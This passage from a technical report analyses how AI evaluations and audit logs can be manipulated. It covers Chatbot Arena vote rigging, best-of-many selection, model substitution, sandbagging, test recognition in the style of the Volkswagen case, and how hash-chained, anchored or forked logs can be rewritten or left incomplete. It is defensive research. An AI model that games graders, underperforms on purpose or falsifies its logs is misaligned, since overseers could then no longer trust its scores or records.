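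The low rate reflects what models currently choose to do more than how much effort a successful attack would take. Only a few models tried to reach the grader, and none were told to persist. The trials before release are better evidence of resistance, although they used AI agents rather than a team of human experts with months to work. The audit could also have missed some exploits, since it counted only cases in which the commands themselves showed what the model was trying to do.

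### How many votes move a ranking

Some evaluations have no fixed answers for an attacker to steal. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the names. It turns all the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Qᵢ − Qⱼ) / s)).

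Qᵢ and Qⱼ are the two ratings, and s sets the scale. The site fits the ratings to the votes, so a model that keeps winning moves up.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that hiding model names is weak protection against people voting for a favourite. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to the same prompt and trained a simple classifier on the words used. With well-chosen prompts, it could recognise most of the models tested more than 95% of the time. An attacker could therefore keep starting conversations until the right model appeared, then vote for it.

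The researchers simulated this attack on records of about 1.7 million real votes rather than on the live website. The table shows some of their results. The last two columns apply one of their proposed defences, which requires an attacker to use a new prompt each time, at about $2.20 per prompt.

| Change in rank | Votes needed | Conversations needed | Cost if each vote needs a new prompt | Cost if each conversation needs one |
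|---|---|---|---|---|
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 | $280 | $22,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | $840 | $53,000 |
| 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 | $2,900 | $187,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | $1,500 | $99,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | $6,900 | $453,000 |

The attacker needs far more conversations than votes because the target model rarely appears in them. Low-ranked models are easier to move in the rankings, partly because they have fewer genuine votes to outweigh.

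Without any defences, Huang and colleagues estimate that the whole attack would cost at most $440, however far the model moves. Nearly all of this pays for collecting answers to 200 prompts to train the classifier. They write the total cost as

⌈N / m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (cost of the classifier),

where N is the number of actions, m is the number that the site allows per account, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Requiring a login raises the first cost, and a limit on use makes the attacker pay it more often. If, for illustration, an account costs $1 and allows 100 conversations, moving a model from fifth to first takes 2,060 accounts and adds $2,060. A puzzle that visitors must solve before voting raises the cost of each action.

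As the table shows, the effect of requiring new prompts depends heavily on how the site applies the rule. If the site rejects repeated prompts only when it counts votes, an attacker can reuse one prompt until the target appears. Rejecting repeated prompts in every conversation makes the attack about 65 times as expensive in most of these cases, though it would inconvenience honest visitors who ask the same question.

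The attack again takes little effort because anyone has the opportunity to vote. The company that made the target model also has an advantage in knowledge. It could keep a record of its model's answers and compare them with those on the website, or train the model to leave a hidden mark in its text. It might then not need a classifier.

### Votes on other models

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. Because the site calculates all the ratings together, a vote between two other models can change the target's rank. The attacker can vote against a rival just above the target, or choose whichever result helps the target most.

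In simulations by Min and colleagues, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target model by about 4 places if the attacker voted only when it appeared, and by about 10 places if the attacker voted in every conversation. Voting in every conversation gained 5 or 6 places even when the target never appeared. Min and colleagues count every conversation as a vote, so 20,000 votes here equal 20,000 conversations in the earlier table. The two studies agree fairly well on the simpler attack, in which the attacker votes only when the target appears. Huang and colleagues needed 24,000 conversations to raise the lowest-ranked model by 4 places.

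These figures are for an attacker who always knows which models are answering. When half the pairs stayed anonymous, the gain from the more efficient attack fell from about 10 places to between 4 and 6. In a more realistic test with 25 models and an imperfect classifier, attackers gained about 5 places with the full voting history and about 3 with only the public ratings.

Min and colleagues also tested several defences. Suspending users who repeatedly gave the same response removed 80% of the gain from one simple version of the attack, but an attacker can avoid this by varying the responses. A statistical check for unusual voting patterns worked better until the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal. The check then caught only 20% of attackers, and attackers kept more than 85% of their gain. Discarding votes that contradicted the existing ratings still let the more efficient attack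 gain at least 6 places.

Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered ratings to detect attackers who copy the public ranking. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

Neither study shows that anyone has rigged the real ranking, and Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts. The site already had bot detection and usage limits and was adding logins and puzzles, so an attack on the live site would cost more than $440.

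### Whether the results apply only to careless tests

Most of these attacks may have succeeded because the tests were badly designed. Many researchers build benchmarks to compare models, without expecting anyone to attack them. Hao Wang, who led the Berkeley work, told Buntz that many agent benchmarks skip the design stages that software projects traditionally went through. A government institute that tests a model for dangerous abilities would presumably keep the grader out of the model's reach, and BenchJack's results are weak evidence of how hard that grader would be to deceive.

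The repair results partly support this objection. A few rounds of repair removed most of the exploits on four benchmarks, which shows that poor design caused many of the near-perfect scores. Wang and colleagues found that repairs held best when the grader's input came from somewhere the agent couldn't control. OWE-Bench follows this principle, and no model managed to tamper with its grader.

But the repairs also show that good protection is hard to add later. After the first repair, BenchJack could still exploit at least 69% of the tasks on six of the ten benchmarks. Fixing these properly would mean moving the grader to a separate environment or preparing new test data, and new scores might then not be comparable with old ones. Wang and colleagues chose benchmarks that leading developers regularly rely on or that were among the newest coding tests, so a buyer who compares published scores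 may be using results from carelessly designed benchmarks.

Even a fairly careful design can leave a gap. The repaired version of SWE-bench Pro cut off the agent's internet access, stored the test files where the agent couldn't change them, and moved the program that reads the results outside the agent's environment. The new exploit failed on all 465 tasks that didn't use Python, but it worked on 171 of the other 266 (64%) because the outside program was reading text that the agent could forge.

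None of these studies measured how many hours a skilled team would need to defeat a well-isolated grader. They also mostly leave out tampering by a company that runs its own evaluation, which isolation does little to prevent.

The objection is weaker for voting leaderboards, because they depend on letting strangers take part and the operator can't put the voters in a separate environment. Huang and colleagues concede that a well-funded attacker could hire many people to submit votes that look legitimate, and that stopping this completely would be almost impossible.

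## Misleading results obtained without altering any record

A score can be misleading even if the grader is sound, the log is complete and nobody has altered any record. There are at least four ways to produce such a score.

| Method | What happens | Who can do it | Main cost | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Someone tests many variants and reports only the best | Whoever decides which results to publish | Extra test runs | A complete list of runs, or a fresh test of the winner |
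| Substitution | The model tested is not the one people use | The developer, or a company that resells access | Keeping a second model | A comparison of the two models' answers |
| Preparation | The developer trains the model on the test items | Anyone who trains the model and can get the items | Getting the items, plus some training | New items of equal difficulty, or a search of the training data |
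| Deliberate underperformance | The tested model does worse than it can | The model, or a developer who trains it to | Very little during the test | Signs of an ability that the score doesn't reflect |

### Selection

Suppose a developer tests k equally good variants of a model. Each score is the true level plus a random error with standard deviation s. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of them is on average

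s × ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single error falls below x standard deviations. This comes to 0.56s for two variants, 1.54s for ten and 2.25s for fifty. The best of ten therefore scores about 1.54s above the true level, although it is no better than the other nine.

If a model has an independent 60% chance of getting each item right on a 500-item test, the standard deviation of its score, s, is about 2.2 percentage points. The best of ten runs would score about 63.4% on average. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because a model tends to get the same items right each time. It also grows slowly with the number of runs, and doubling the gain from ten runs would take more than 500.

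Variants differ in quality, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a better model. If the variants' true levels have a standard deviation of t and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of s, the highest of ten scores is on average about 1.54 × √(s² + t²) above their mean. A share t² / (s² + t²) of that lead reflects real quality, so when s and t are equal, half of it is luck. Choosing the best variant is ordinary product development, but the published score misleads when the developer reports the winning result without retesting the winner or saying how many others it tried.

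### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies were testing many unreleased model variants under false names on Chatbot Arena, the voting website described above, and publishing only the score of the one they preferred. From January to March 2025, the paper counted 27 such variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including the Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

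Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they used its models to try the method. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their figures are inconsistent. In one place they say that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. LMArena, the company that runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also says that the gap between the identical copies was within the expected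 error.

LMArena is probably right about both the simulation and the identical copies. The copies' scores had error margins of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the standard error s is about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so the copies' 17-point gap is unremarkable. But picking the top scorer from many variants favors those whose error is upward. With s at 11, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high, which is more than the gap that put the identical copies four places apart. LMArena's own figure implies an s of about 5, which is plausible if each score rests on more votes. Inflation of 10 to 20 points is far below 100 but still enough to change the order of closely matched models.

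The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call the testing policy undisclosed, while LMArena says it published the policy in March 2024 and lets any developer submit as many variants as the site has room for. Equal access would be fairer to developers, but it wouldn't make the selected scores more accurate.

Fresh votes correct a lucky score. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the 1,000 that produced the score, about a third of the luck remains. If it counts only the new votes, none remains. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 2026, still allows developers to test multiple variants, but Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in.

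Singh and colleagues could count the variants only because the site showed them to the public. If a company tests 27 variants on its own machines, outsiders have no such way to count them.

### Preparation

Preparation means training a model on the items that will later test it, or on close copies of them. A developer can do this deliberately, or by accident when web pages collected for training contain test items. Keeping the items secret helps only until someone uses them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that when evaluators send questions to a model through the developer's own systems, the developer can record them. They give this as a reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and not on the fully hidden ones.

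Training on questions similar to a test's can also raise a model's score. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts that resemble those on Chatbot Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues note that the ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena rankings have a correlation of 98.6%, but a correlation across existing models doesn't show that training for one test would help equally on the other.

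Preparation and selection can reinforce each other, because testing more private variants can also yield more prompts to prepare with. When Singh and colleagues ran three private variants instead of one, the share of the site's prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

The best evidence of preparation is a large drop in the score on new items that are no harder than the old ones. An auditor with access to the training data can also search it for the test items, though a simple search may miss paraphrases.

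### Substitution

A developer may have good reason to test one model and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the traits that make a model commercially useful can conflict with those that help it do well in an outside evaluation. For example, a cautious version may pass a safety test but attract fewer customers than a more obliging one.

In 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on Chatbot Arena in a version called "Experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. LMArena blamed how Meta had interpreted LMArena's policy, published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and arranged to test the released version. The votes were genuine, but they were cast on a different model from the one people could download.

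A developer that wants a score listed before general release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the score until it can test the public version. A false confirmation is therefore risky only if somebody compares the two models.

Resellers can also substitute models, usually to save money. An outside researcher may then run an honest test, keep perfect records and publish the result under the wrong model's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. It checked eight models at each of three of these resellers, and in 11 of the 24 cases the answers matched a different model from the one advertised.

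### Checking which model is answering

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used a fingerprint test, which sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models. When they tried the test on substitutions they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutes. Errors at those rates could hardly explain 11 mismatches. They caution that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but does not prove it or show what the reseller intended.

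Their results also show that a model can pass an identity check and fail a performance check, or the reverse. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on a medical exam through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, yet the fingerprint test identified it correctly at all three. At one reseller, the model sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave answers that looked like those of a cheaper model, Qwen2.5-7B. The two models score almost the same on hard science questions (44.61% and 42.93%) but differ widely on competition mathematics (14.44% and 3.33%). A buyer who checked only the science score would probably miss the switch.

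Subtler substitutions are harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested quantized models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. Text classifiers that tell different models apart about 98% of the time did no better than chance at telling a quantized model from the original. A statistical comparison of the outputs became almost useless when only 20% of the answers came from the quantized model. Cai and colleagues also warn that a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. They conclude that no software-only method reliably catches a determined provider.

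Later methods are better at detecting partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make all the answers more or less surprising together, so the method first adjusts for this shift. It then counts the answers that are still highly surprising and compares that count with what honest settings produce. A check of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes of computing. Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

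In one of the other three settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers. The method caught this substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older release wrote a quarter of the answers. This failure is serious because an older release is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money. The method also needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on models whose developers keep the weights private.

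Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, detect substituted models without needing their weights. They ask for random numbers or strings, which each model chooses in its own way. The auditor needs only a trusted source of the genuine model's answers. When a substitute handled 30% of requests, the method detected it 85% of the time on average, but only for pairs of models that earlier measurements had shown to be distinguishable. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that were serving the same model, because they used different precision or low-level software. An alarm may therefore reflect a technical difference that the provider considers legitimate. The paper also cites work that trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

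Model substitution is therefore easy to test for but hard to rule out. A provider that swaps in an unrelated model risks being caught, but statistical tests often miss a quantized version, a previous release, or a substitute that answers only a small share of queries. A hardware attestation tying the score to a particular model would make these tests unnecessary, if the provider agreed to supply it.

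### Configuration drift and unrepresentative audits

A deployed model can also stop matching the tested one without anyone intending to deceive. One cause is configuration drift, the gradual change of a system's settings and surrounding software after a test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, quantization and new system prompts (standing instructions to the model) among the ways a deployed model can change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

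The software used to run a model can change its score. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested the same weights on the same hardware with six different programs. One model's score on school mathematics problems ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%, the largest score gap in the main experiment, and its vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards varied by 8.9 percentage points. On a different type of chip, the largest score gap was 17.2 points. But in 17 of the main experiment's 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the highest and lowest scores differed by less than 6 points, and changing the program rarely altered the models' ranking.

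Pape and colleagues surveyed about 35,000 papers and found that researchers rarely report which program they used. A developer could exploit this by trying all six programs and publishing the highest score, which would be another case of selection. No one could tell from the records alone whether the developer had done this or chosen the software innocently.

Monitoring a model for changes can show when an audit has gone out of date. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token (a word or piece of a word) and tracks the probabilities the model assigns. The method can detect a single step of further training at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only if the provider reveals those probabilities, and it can't show whether a change matters.

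Monitoring does not help if the auditor examined the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a part as the whole, such as judging a company's safety only by the model it sells when it also uses others internally. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every model version an arbitrary identification number, which would let an evaluator and a customer compare versions without revealing how the model works. The number helps only if the company cannot attach it to a different model.

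*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators lasting access to the model version they tested, even after the company replaces it. Others could then repeat the test, and the company would find it harder to publish only its best runs. Access is often much shorter. The paper reports that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

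### Deliberate underperformance

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can mean that the model lacks the ability or that it has the ability but didn't use it. A developer could train a model to fail certain kinds of question, or a model might underperform on them without anyone intending it. Either way, the log would contain the model's real answers, correctly graded as wrong. Charnock and colleagues report that access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can help evaluators distinguish apparent underperformance from a true limit. If the model reasons its way to the right answer and then gives a wrong one, the chain of thought reveals the underperformance, but a lack of suspicious reasoning doesn't rule it out.

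### The Volkswagen emissions case

Ordinary software can also behave differently during a test. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

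The laboratories' measurements were correct, and the cars they tested ran the same software as the cars on sale, so the software fingerprints would have matched. Better protection for the test records would have made no difference, because the deception was built into the cars.

Independent measurements under other conditions exposed Volkswagen's deception. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was generally within the limit. These results did not prove intent, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found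 that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software.

Changing the test conditions worked because the software relied on recognising one known procedure. Evaluators can take a similar approach with an AI model by comparing its answers in the evaluation with its answers to unannounced requests that look like normal use. One surprising measurement is rarely enough, since in this case the company could offer innocent explanations until further tests ruled them out.

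### Whether these methods belong in a tampering rating

The argument for including these results in the assessment is that people rely on a score to learn about a model, and a misleading score does the same damage whether or not somebody edited a file. An attacker will also choose the easiest route. To raise a score from 60% to 63.4% on a 500-item test, a forger must change 17 grades and perhaps write 17 believable solutions. With the independent errors assumed earlier, a company could expect the same gain from running the test ten times and publishing the best result. If a rating covers only forgery, a company could earn a high rating while leaving the easier method open.

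The argument against counting these methods in a log's rating is that controls on a record can't stop them. Hash chains, signatures and restricted access protect the test's output, which in these cases is genuine. If the rating had to allow for selection or preparation, a well-protected log and an unprotected one might get the same low score, and a buyer could no longer tell which is harder to forge. Some of the causes are also innocent. Choosing the best variant is normal, test items leak into training data by accident, and drift can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

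The definition of tampering used so far does not settle how to classify all of these cases. Secretly replacing the tested model counts as tampering because it changes the procedure, even though the log is authentic. Preparing the model changes it before an otherwise honest procedure begins, and selecting results changes only which ones people see.

The most useful approach is probably to rate two claims separately. The first is that the stored result is what the harness and grader produced. The second is that the model on sale would perform this well on similar tasks. The second is always at least as easy to undermine, because a forged record undermines both. A log could then get a high rating for the first claim while the evaluation gets a low one for the second.

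Some controls would bring the two ratings closer together. If a developer has to register every run with an outside party before it knows the score, it can hide a bad run only by breaking that rule or falsifying the register. Selection then becomes a problem of missing records, which an auditor can investigate. A model identifier that customers can check would similarly turn substitution into a problem with the records. Preparation and deliberate underperformance are harder to detect this way, because a complete and accurate record of the test can still leave out what the model learned beforehand or what it could have done.

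## How hard audit logs are to rewrite or leave incomplete

An audit log can mislead because someone changed an entry after the software wrote it (a lack of integrity), because the software left out an event (a lack of completeness), or because an entry was false from the start (a lack of truthfulness). If an AI assistant deletes a customer's file and the log records "file archived", the log is untruthful even if nobody edits it. If the log records nothing about the deletion, it is incomplete even if all its entries are intact.

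Cryptography can protect a log's integrity with little overhead, but it protects the other two properties much less. How hard a log is to tamper with therefore depends on which property the attacker needs to break.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the previous fingerprint, the entry's sequence number and the entry itself:

Fᵢ = H(Fᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ).

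In a hash-chained log, each entry's fingerprint is a hash of that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing entry 500 therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one. Removing or swapping entries also breaks the chain. To make an edited log pass a check, an attacker has to recompute every fingerprint from the edit onwards.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested this on a log of 10,000 entries by editing, deleting and reordering entries at ten positions. An ordinary log revealed none of the changes. The chain exposed every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its fingerprint.

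The simulated attacker left the later fingerprints unchanged, but a competent attacker would recompute them. Anyone who can write to the file can do this, because the hash function is public. At a million hashes a second, recomputing a chain of ten million entries takes about ten seconds. Even at the 48 microseconds per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their Python prototype, it would take eight minutes.

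Signing the latest fingerprint stops outsiders without the private key from rewriting the log undetected. But the owner has the key, and needs only the same ten seconds and one new signature to rewrite it. A locally signed chain is therefore almost no evidence that the owner hasn't done so.

### Forward integrity

An intruder who takes over the logging computer will often find the key that authenticates log entries. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a property called forward integrity, which prevents such an intruder from forging entries dated before the break-in.

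The computer starts with a secret key, K₀, and a trusted party keeps a copy elsewhere. The computer uses each key for one entry or one short period, derives the next key with a one-way function, Kᵢ₊₁ = G(Kᵢ), and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives in period 900 can compute K₉₀₁ from K₉₀₀, but cannot work backwards to K₈₉₉. The trusted party can compute all the keys from K₀ and check every entry. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method of this kind that takes little computation and also keeps the intruder from reading the earlier entries.

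With forward integrity, an intruder who wants to hide an event has to break in before it happens. After breaking in, they can still write false entries or stop the log in a way that looks like a crash. Forward integrity also gives little protection against the owner, who can keep a copy of the initial key, K₀, and forge the whole log later. An auditor could supply K₀ instead, but an administrator who is present on the first day may be able to copy it before the computer erases it.

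### Merkle trees

Proving that one entry belongs to a long hash chain can mean recomputing millions of hashes. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the owner supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. The reader combines these with the entry's hash and checks that the result matches the root.

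Each level halves the number of hashes, so a log of 1,048,576 entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. The reader doesn't need to see any other entries, so a bank could prove to an investigator that one transaction is in its log without revealing its other customers' transactions.

The hash tree makes checking easier, but it also makes rewriting easier for a log owner who controls the root. After changing one entry in a million, the owner has to recompute only that entry's hash and the 20 above it. The tree makes the change detectable only if someone else already has the old root.

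### Anchoring and the interval it leaves open

After an outside party has received the log's latest fingerprint or root, rewriting an earlier entry unnoticed means changing that party's copy as well.

Anchoring protects log entries only once the anchor arrives. If a company anchors its log at 2:00 and 3:00, at 2:50 it can still rewrite everything logged since 2:00. More frequent anchors shorten this interval but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues anchored the roots of their Merkle trees on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. They measured the computing work on a test network and projected the cost for 100,000 entries, assuming one entry per second and fixed prices.

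| Entries per anchor | Longest exposed interval | Cost on Ethereum's main network | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

On the cheaper network, cost is hardly a reason to leave an hour of log entries unanchored. But a dishonest owner can still delay an anchor and claim that the network was down, and no one will notice unless someone watches for late anchors.

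An owner could also anchor two different logs and decide later which one to show. To prevent this, the Agent Flight Recorder requires the operator to announce in advance which account its anchors will come from. If two anchors from that account have the same position in the sequence, the earlier one counts. Without such an announcement, an auditor can't be sure that the log they are shown is the only one. Anchoring also doesn't preserve the log. If the company deletes every copy, the remaining fingerprints show that a log existed but can't be used to restore its contents.

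### Different versions for different readers

A company can keep two versions of a log and show one to the regulator and the other to a customer. Each version has a valid chain, so neither reader will find anything wrong by checking only their own copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten such forks and exposed all of them by comparing them with the anchored roots, after the chain and the Merkle tree had exposed none.

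Readers can also expose a fork by comparing fingerprints with each other. If one reader has an older fingerprint, the owner can supply a short proof that the older log is the beginning of the newer one. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on this idea. Its designers wanted readers to exchange fingerprints but left the method to future work (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026, *NovaFabric*).

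Later researchers proposed witnesses, independent parties who sign each new fingerprint before readers accept it. An honest witness signs only one version of the log. If there are n witnesses and readers require q signatures, a company that wants to show two versions needs at least 2q − n witnesses to sign both. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness can be enough. Requiring four signatures raises this to three dishonest witnesses, but doesn't increase the computing power the company needs.

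### Rating three designs against one administrator

The attack potential points used in security certification can also be used to compare these mechanisms. Suppose an administrator wants to change one log entry without an auditor noticing. The administrator can write to the log and use the company's signing key, and the logging software is public. The auditor has no earlier copy of the log.

To rewrite an entry that the company has already anchored, the administrator has to change the fingerprint held by the outside party. We assume that this takes an expert two months and requires standard equipment, confidential information and more than a month of unnoticed access.

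| Design and entry | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain file, any entry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locally signed chain, any entry | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Chain anchored hourly outside, entry not yet anchored | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Chain anchored hourly outside, older entry | 7 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

The first three totals are in the Basic band, which is too low for any certification level. The signed chain scores 3 points more than the plain file only because the administrator must be able to write or run a short program. With an hourly anchor, the administrator must act before the next anchor, but a prepared program needs only seconds.

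The total of 30 depends on how well the outside party protects its copy. If the company sends its fingerprints to a careless subsidiary, a proficient person with restricted information and easy access might change a fingerprint in two weeks. That attack scores 2 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 9, which is Basic again. An analyst should therefore rate both the log and the party that holds the fingerprints.

All three designs are weak against leaving entries out. A proficient administrator who controls the settings could turn off logging for one command in less than a day, which scores 3. The anchored log therefore deserves two ratings, 30 for rewriting old entries and 3 for leaving out new ones. A single rating would have to be 3, because an attacker can choose the easier method.

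### A valid chain over false entries

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested a hash chain on logs that were false from the moment they were written. They added the chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and made the agent's software falsify those records as it wrote them. The software left out a model reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the software had computed the fingerprints from the false entries, which were not changed afterwards.

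The researchers exposed all 28 falsehoods by comparing the agent's own log with a second log that the agent's software could not write to. One part of the second log recorded every message to and from the model, and the other recorded every program that started and every file that changed. Anything that appeared only in the second log was an omission from the agent's log, and anything that appeared only in the agent's log was an addition or alteration.

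This was the easiest test, because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a stricter one, they fixed the rules for comparison before running 84 new sessions with a model from another company. They altered copies of 66 records, and the comparison detected 64 of the alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 original records, but found real omissions in 15. In an earlier test, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records despite the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, mostly because of one harmless feature of the formats. A company that adopts this method for a new log format will probably get similar false alarms at first.

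Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and, in two rounds of 50 attempts, asked it to add false text that the comparison would miss. Across both rounds, the original comparison caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record. A version with a one-line fix, made after the first round, caught all 50 attempts in the second.

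The second log needs both of its parts, the log of messages and the log of programs. In another experiment, the agent's software changed failing test results to passing ones before the model saw them, so the log of messages contained the same false results as the agent's record. The log of programs had stored each test program's exit code, which exposed the false results in all 11 runs in which a test failed.

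All this assumes that whoever runs the outside log is honest. A company that controls both logs can falsify both. When the model comes from a separate company, that company's stored copies of the calls provide another check. Dai and colleagues compared 708 of these copies with the outside log, and all matched exactly.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for having a second log. Dai and colleagues tested three language models, and the one best at telling altered records from unaltered ones detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

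Logs can also be incomplete without an attacker. SWE-agent, another coding agent, left tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs with its ordinary software. For example, if the model requested several actions in one reply, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

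### Why integrity cannot establish completeness

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no protection of a log's entries can show that the log is complete. The proof has four premises:

- The company under audit writes its own log and may sign it.
- The company can leave out an action, but never records one that didn't happen.
- Independent systems, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the company's agent team can't alter those records.
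- A sound auditor calls a claim supported only if it is true, and contradicted only if it is false.

Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. The agent may have sent only two emails, both with approval, or it may also have sent a third without approval, which the company left out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, including its signatures, chains and anchors, so an auditor who sees only the log must give the same verdict in both. Since "supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one of the cases, the auditor can only call the claim undecidable.

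The same reasoning applies whenever an extra violation would leave all the independent records unchanged. If every email has to pass through a gateway that keeps its own log, the third email would appear in that log and the two histories would look different. But the gateway also has to identify the sender. In one of Zhao's examples, the gateway shows four emails and the agent's log shows three, but a person may have sent the fourth from the same account.

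The second premise is unrealistic, since the software in the *Hearsay* experiment did invent entries. Dropping it doesn't help the company, because even more histories could then have produced the same log.

Auditors rarely need certainty. They could secretly cause 100 events and check whether all of them appear in the log. If the software randomly missed 3% of events, the chance of finding all 100 would be about 5%. This test can detect software that drops events at random, but a company that hides one particular email would easily pass it.

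Missing entries are easier to detect in evaluation logs than in other logs, because the auditor knows in advance what an evaluation log should contain. If a test has 500 items and the log has 499 results, one is missing. But the list of items doesn't reveal whole runs that the company left unreported. Detecting those would take a register of runs kept outside the company.

### Three logging designs and their attackers

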